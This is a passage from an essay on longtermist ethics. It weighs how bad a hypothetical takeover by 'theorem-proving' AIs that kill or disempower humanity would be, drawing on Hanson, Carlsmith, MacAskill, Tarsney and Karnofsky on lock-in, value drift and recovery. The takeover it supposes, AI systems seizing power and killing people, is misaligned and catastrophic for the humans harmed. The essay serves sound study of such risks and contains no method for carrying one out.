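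Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test, because almost any being is glad that nobody replaced it with one that had different values. Creatures that wanted to maximize suffering would be glad too. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made our values more Greek. If someone could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reflection has caused most changes in values. If he is correct, the Greeks might have been right, by their own standards, to resist some of those changes, and we might be right to resist future ones.

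Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort with this conclusion, since people who try to control future generations can become tyrants. But influencing which values future people start with is different from brainwashing someone who already exists. It also doesn't require fixing today's values in place, because people could leave room for changes they would endorse on reflection.

Even a modest chance of solving the problem of drift would make a large difference in the model. Suppose humans have a 10% chance of finding a way to keep their future good for the whole billion years, and otherwise it stays good for only a million. With a one-in-ten chance of recovery after a million-year lock-in, the expected loss from the takeover rises from 0.1% to about 9%. Nearly all of this comes from losing the chance to solve drift. Carlsmith's reply is therefore strongest if drift can be solved. If no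 amount of effort could slow it, people would have no way to get the influence they still had reason to want.

### The wash-out objection

Many people doubt that anyone can deliberately improve the far future. They expect the effects of our actions to "wash out", meaning that later events will eventually erase them. They often make an exception for extinction, which can permanently leave the world without a civilization. They conclude that people who care about the long term should work on preventing extinction and not expect to improve the values or institutions of those who survive.

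MacAskill, writing for Forethought, points out that anyone who reasons this way also loses the long-term case for preventing an AI takeover. If theorem-proving AIs disempowered or killed everyone, they would probably go on to build a growing civilization of their own. Unlike extinction, which may leave no civilization, a takeover mainly changes who runs it. It is therefore bad in the long term only if AI would run civilization worse than humans would. MacAskill sees no strong reason to allow that judgment while refusing to judge whether the future would go better under American or Chinese dominance.

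A defender of the wash-out view could answer that human-led futures resemble each other much more than they resemble rule by AI. MacAskill replies that human-led futures probably still vary enormously in value. But we can coherently be more confident about some comparisons than others. Even if we don't know which country should lead, we can be fairly sure that a galaxy of unconscious machines checking proofs would be worse than a galaxy of happy humans. MacAskill's point defeats the claim that all effects on the quality of civilization wash out, but someone could still hold that only the largest ones last.

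Extinction is also less of a special case than it seems. MacAskill suggests that preventing it could be worth 75% less than it first appears, because an equally good civilization might replace ours. He expects uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured by its variance, to shrink by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or an AI takeover.

### Tarsney's model of cancelling events

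Christian Tarsney's *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* quantifies the worry that long-run effects don't last. Tarsney distinguishes two versions of this worry: that nothing we can do would substantially improve the far future, or that some actions would but we can't tell which. Tarsney finds the second much more plausible, because someone who knew the chances of every possible outcome could surely find some way to help.

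The model compares a world that starts in a good state with one that starts in a bad state. A negative event puts either world in the bad state, and a positive event puts either in the good state, so the first event of either kind ends the difference between them. If these events occur at a constant hazard rate of *r* per year, the difference lasts at least *t* years with probability e^(−*rt*).

An action that raises the probability of the good state by *p* then has an expected value of

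*p* × ∫ (*v*ₑ + *v*ₛ*n*(*st*)) e^(−*rt*) d*t*,

where the integral runs from 1,000 years after the present until the universe can no longer support intelligent life, and *t* counts the years from that starting point. Here *v*ₑ is the yearly value of the good state on Earth, *v*ₛ is its yearly value around each settled star, *s* is the speed at which settlement spreads, and *n*(*st*) is the number of stars within the distance reached by time *t*. That number grows roughly with the cube of time, while the exponential term reduces the value of each later year, just as a discount rate would.

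Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programs would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on reducing existential risk would lower the chance of catastrophe by 2 × 10^−14, which Tarsney considers a very pessimistic estimate. If civilization spreads to other stars, reducing existential risk is better as long as *r* is below about 0.000135 per year, so that the difference lasts at least 7,400 years on average. If civilization stays on Earth, *r* has to be below about 0.000000012, for an average of 83 million years. With more optimistic figures for the reduction in risk and for how much value our solar system could support, the limit for an Earth-bound civilization rises to about 0.006.

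Nobody knows the true rate, and this uncertainty favors long-term work because the low rates contribute so much to its expected value. Suppose someone gives space settlement a one-in-1,000 chance and, if it happens, a one-in-1,000 chance that *r* is one in a million or less. Reducing existential risk is still about 47 times as valuable as the health programs. But the advantage then comes from an outcome with a probability of around 2 × 10^−20. Tarsney warns that it may be fanatical to base decisions on such tiny chances of enormous benefits, and leaves open whether we should.

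The thresholds don't carry over directly to an AI takeover. In Tarsney's example, the good state is that the part of the universe we could reach contains an intelligent civilization, and the theorem-provers might count as one. For a takeover, we would have to compare human-led and AI-led civilizations instead. Tarsney suspects that changes to values and institutions are easier to undo than extinction, which would mean a higher *r*.

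Tarsney's approach still clarifies the dispute between Hanson and Carlsmith, because it treats the end of a good future and the end of a bad one alike. The stakes are very large only if both futures would last. If human-led futures go bad at a rate *a* and AI-led ones turn good at a rate *b*, the difference between them lasts 1/(*a* + *b*) years on average. For example, if human values would stay good for 10,000 years on average and a lock-in would take a billion years to end in recovery, the takeover would make a difference for only about 10,000 years.

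### What would matter without any lock-in

Karnofsky thinks most of the case that this may be the most important century ever would hold even if lock-in were impossible. AI could still bring about a world in which humans were no longer the main force. This century would then be our last chance to shape that transition, even if billions of unpredictable years followed. He also thinks the possibility of lock-in raises the stakes further.

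This makes the transition extremely important for humanity, but it doesn't show that shaping it well would improve the distant future. If later events erased every effect, how the transition went would make no difference to anyone living a million years from now. Karnofsky's other argument partly answers this objection. Suppose a chosen lock-in, predictable competition and a truly open future are equally likely, and events this century decide which one happens. Then even if the future turns out to be open, the most important event may have been the one that kept it open.

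The harm to people alive today doesn't depend on whether the lock-in lasts forever. If the theorem-provers killed everyone, about eight billion people would die whether the regime then lasted a century or a trillion years. Survivors who lost all say over their society would never get it back under any lock-in that outlasted them, including one that ended after 150 years.

*Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* parodies Hanson's position as the view that we should be fairly content for AIs to murder us in the next decade, since future humans won't share our values anyway. This is unfair to Hanson, who considers a sudden takeover by a single AI implausible. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he also acknowledges a real difference, which is that such a takeover would be less likely to preserve the property rights of obsolete humans. But the parody does point to another difference that the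 comparison with human drift leaves out, since people who dislike their great-grandchildren's values still get to live out their own lives.

These losses alone could justify a large effort. In the public health example, Tarsney values each life saved at about 30 years of healthy life. On that basis, a takeover that killed eight billion people would destroy 240 billion years of healthy life. Spending $1 million on prevention would match the health programs if it lowered the probability of such a takeover by one in 24 million, even if future generations counted for nothing. It is uncertain whether anyone can achieve that. Tarsney cites an estimate that implies a reduction in extinction risk of one in ten million per $1 million, which would be more than enough. The pessimistic figure of 2 × 10^−14 falls short by a factor of about two million.

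### What follows under different ethical views

Someone who cares only about people alive today should try to prevent or delay a takeover and can ignore the question of permanence. Archives that help a civilization recover 10,000 years from now would not help anyone alive today.

Someone who gives every future year equal weight should care about recovery too, though usually less than about prevention. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10%, the chance of recovering from one is also 10%, and humans would otherwise keep the future good. Lowering the chance of a takeover by one percentage point saves about 0.9% of the future's expected value. Raising the chance of recovery by one point saves about 0.1%, because recovery matters only if a takeover happens. If the chance of a takeover were 90%, the two changes would be about equally valuable.

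This view also gives a reason to be careful about how we prevent a catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, describes a strong world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilization 5% less valuable from then on. Refusing it leaves 99% of the future's expected value, while accepting it leaves 95%. A permanent government set up to stop the theorem-provers could likewise lose more value than it saves, especially if their rule would have been short and recovery likely.

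Discounting the far future makes the whole future less important, but it also makes a long temporary lock-in almost as bad as a permanent one. At a discount rate of 1% per year, all future years together are worth as much as 100 years at today's value. A lock-in that lasts *t* years and is certain to end in recovery destroys 1 − e^(−0.01*t*) of that total, which is 63% for a century and 99.995% for a thousand years. An argument that the theorem-provers would fall after a million years would therefore make no practical difference. The discount would also make later drift in human values negligible.

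Some people think there is a limit to how good the future can be, so extra good years add less and less value. Forethought illustrates this intuition with a peaceful society of 100 billion very happy people. Most of us wouldn't accept a 99.9% risk of that society's painless extinction for a small chance of something even better. To see how such a limit changes the model, suppose *x* million good years have a value of tanh(*x*), a function that levels off at 1. One million good years then have 76% of the greatest possible value, and three million have more than 99%.

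On this view, a million-year lock-in destroys almost no value if recovery is certain, because plenty of good years remain. But human drift also reduces the stakes much less than it does when every good year counts equally. Suppose a human-led future would have stayed good for only a million years, after which either future would have had a one-in-ten chance of going well. The takeover then destroys about 69% of the greatest possible value, rather than 0.1%, because the first million good years matter most and humans would probably never get them back.

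People who give priority to preventing suffering might not want the lock-in to end. Suppose the theorem-provers feel nothing and keep no conscious beings, so that their rule contains no suffering after the takeover. If they lost power after a million years, and their replacement had a 1% chance of causing immense suffering for the rest of the billion years, the expected result would be about ten million years of such suffering, compared with none if they had stayed in power.

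If the theorem-provers ran billions of conscious copies in misery, every additional year of their rule would make the outcome worse, and so would the chance that a successor would treat the copies just as badly. People with this priority therefore have reason to work on which minds AI systems create, how those minds are treated and how to avoid wars between AI powers. They would have to judge a human-led future by the same standard, since humans could also create digital minds that suffer.
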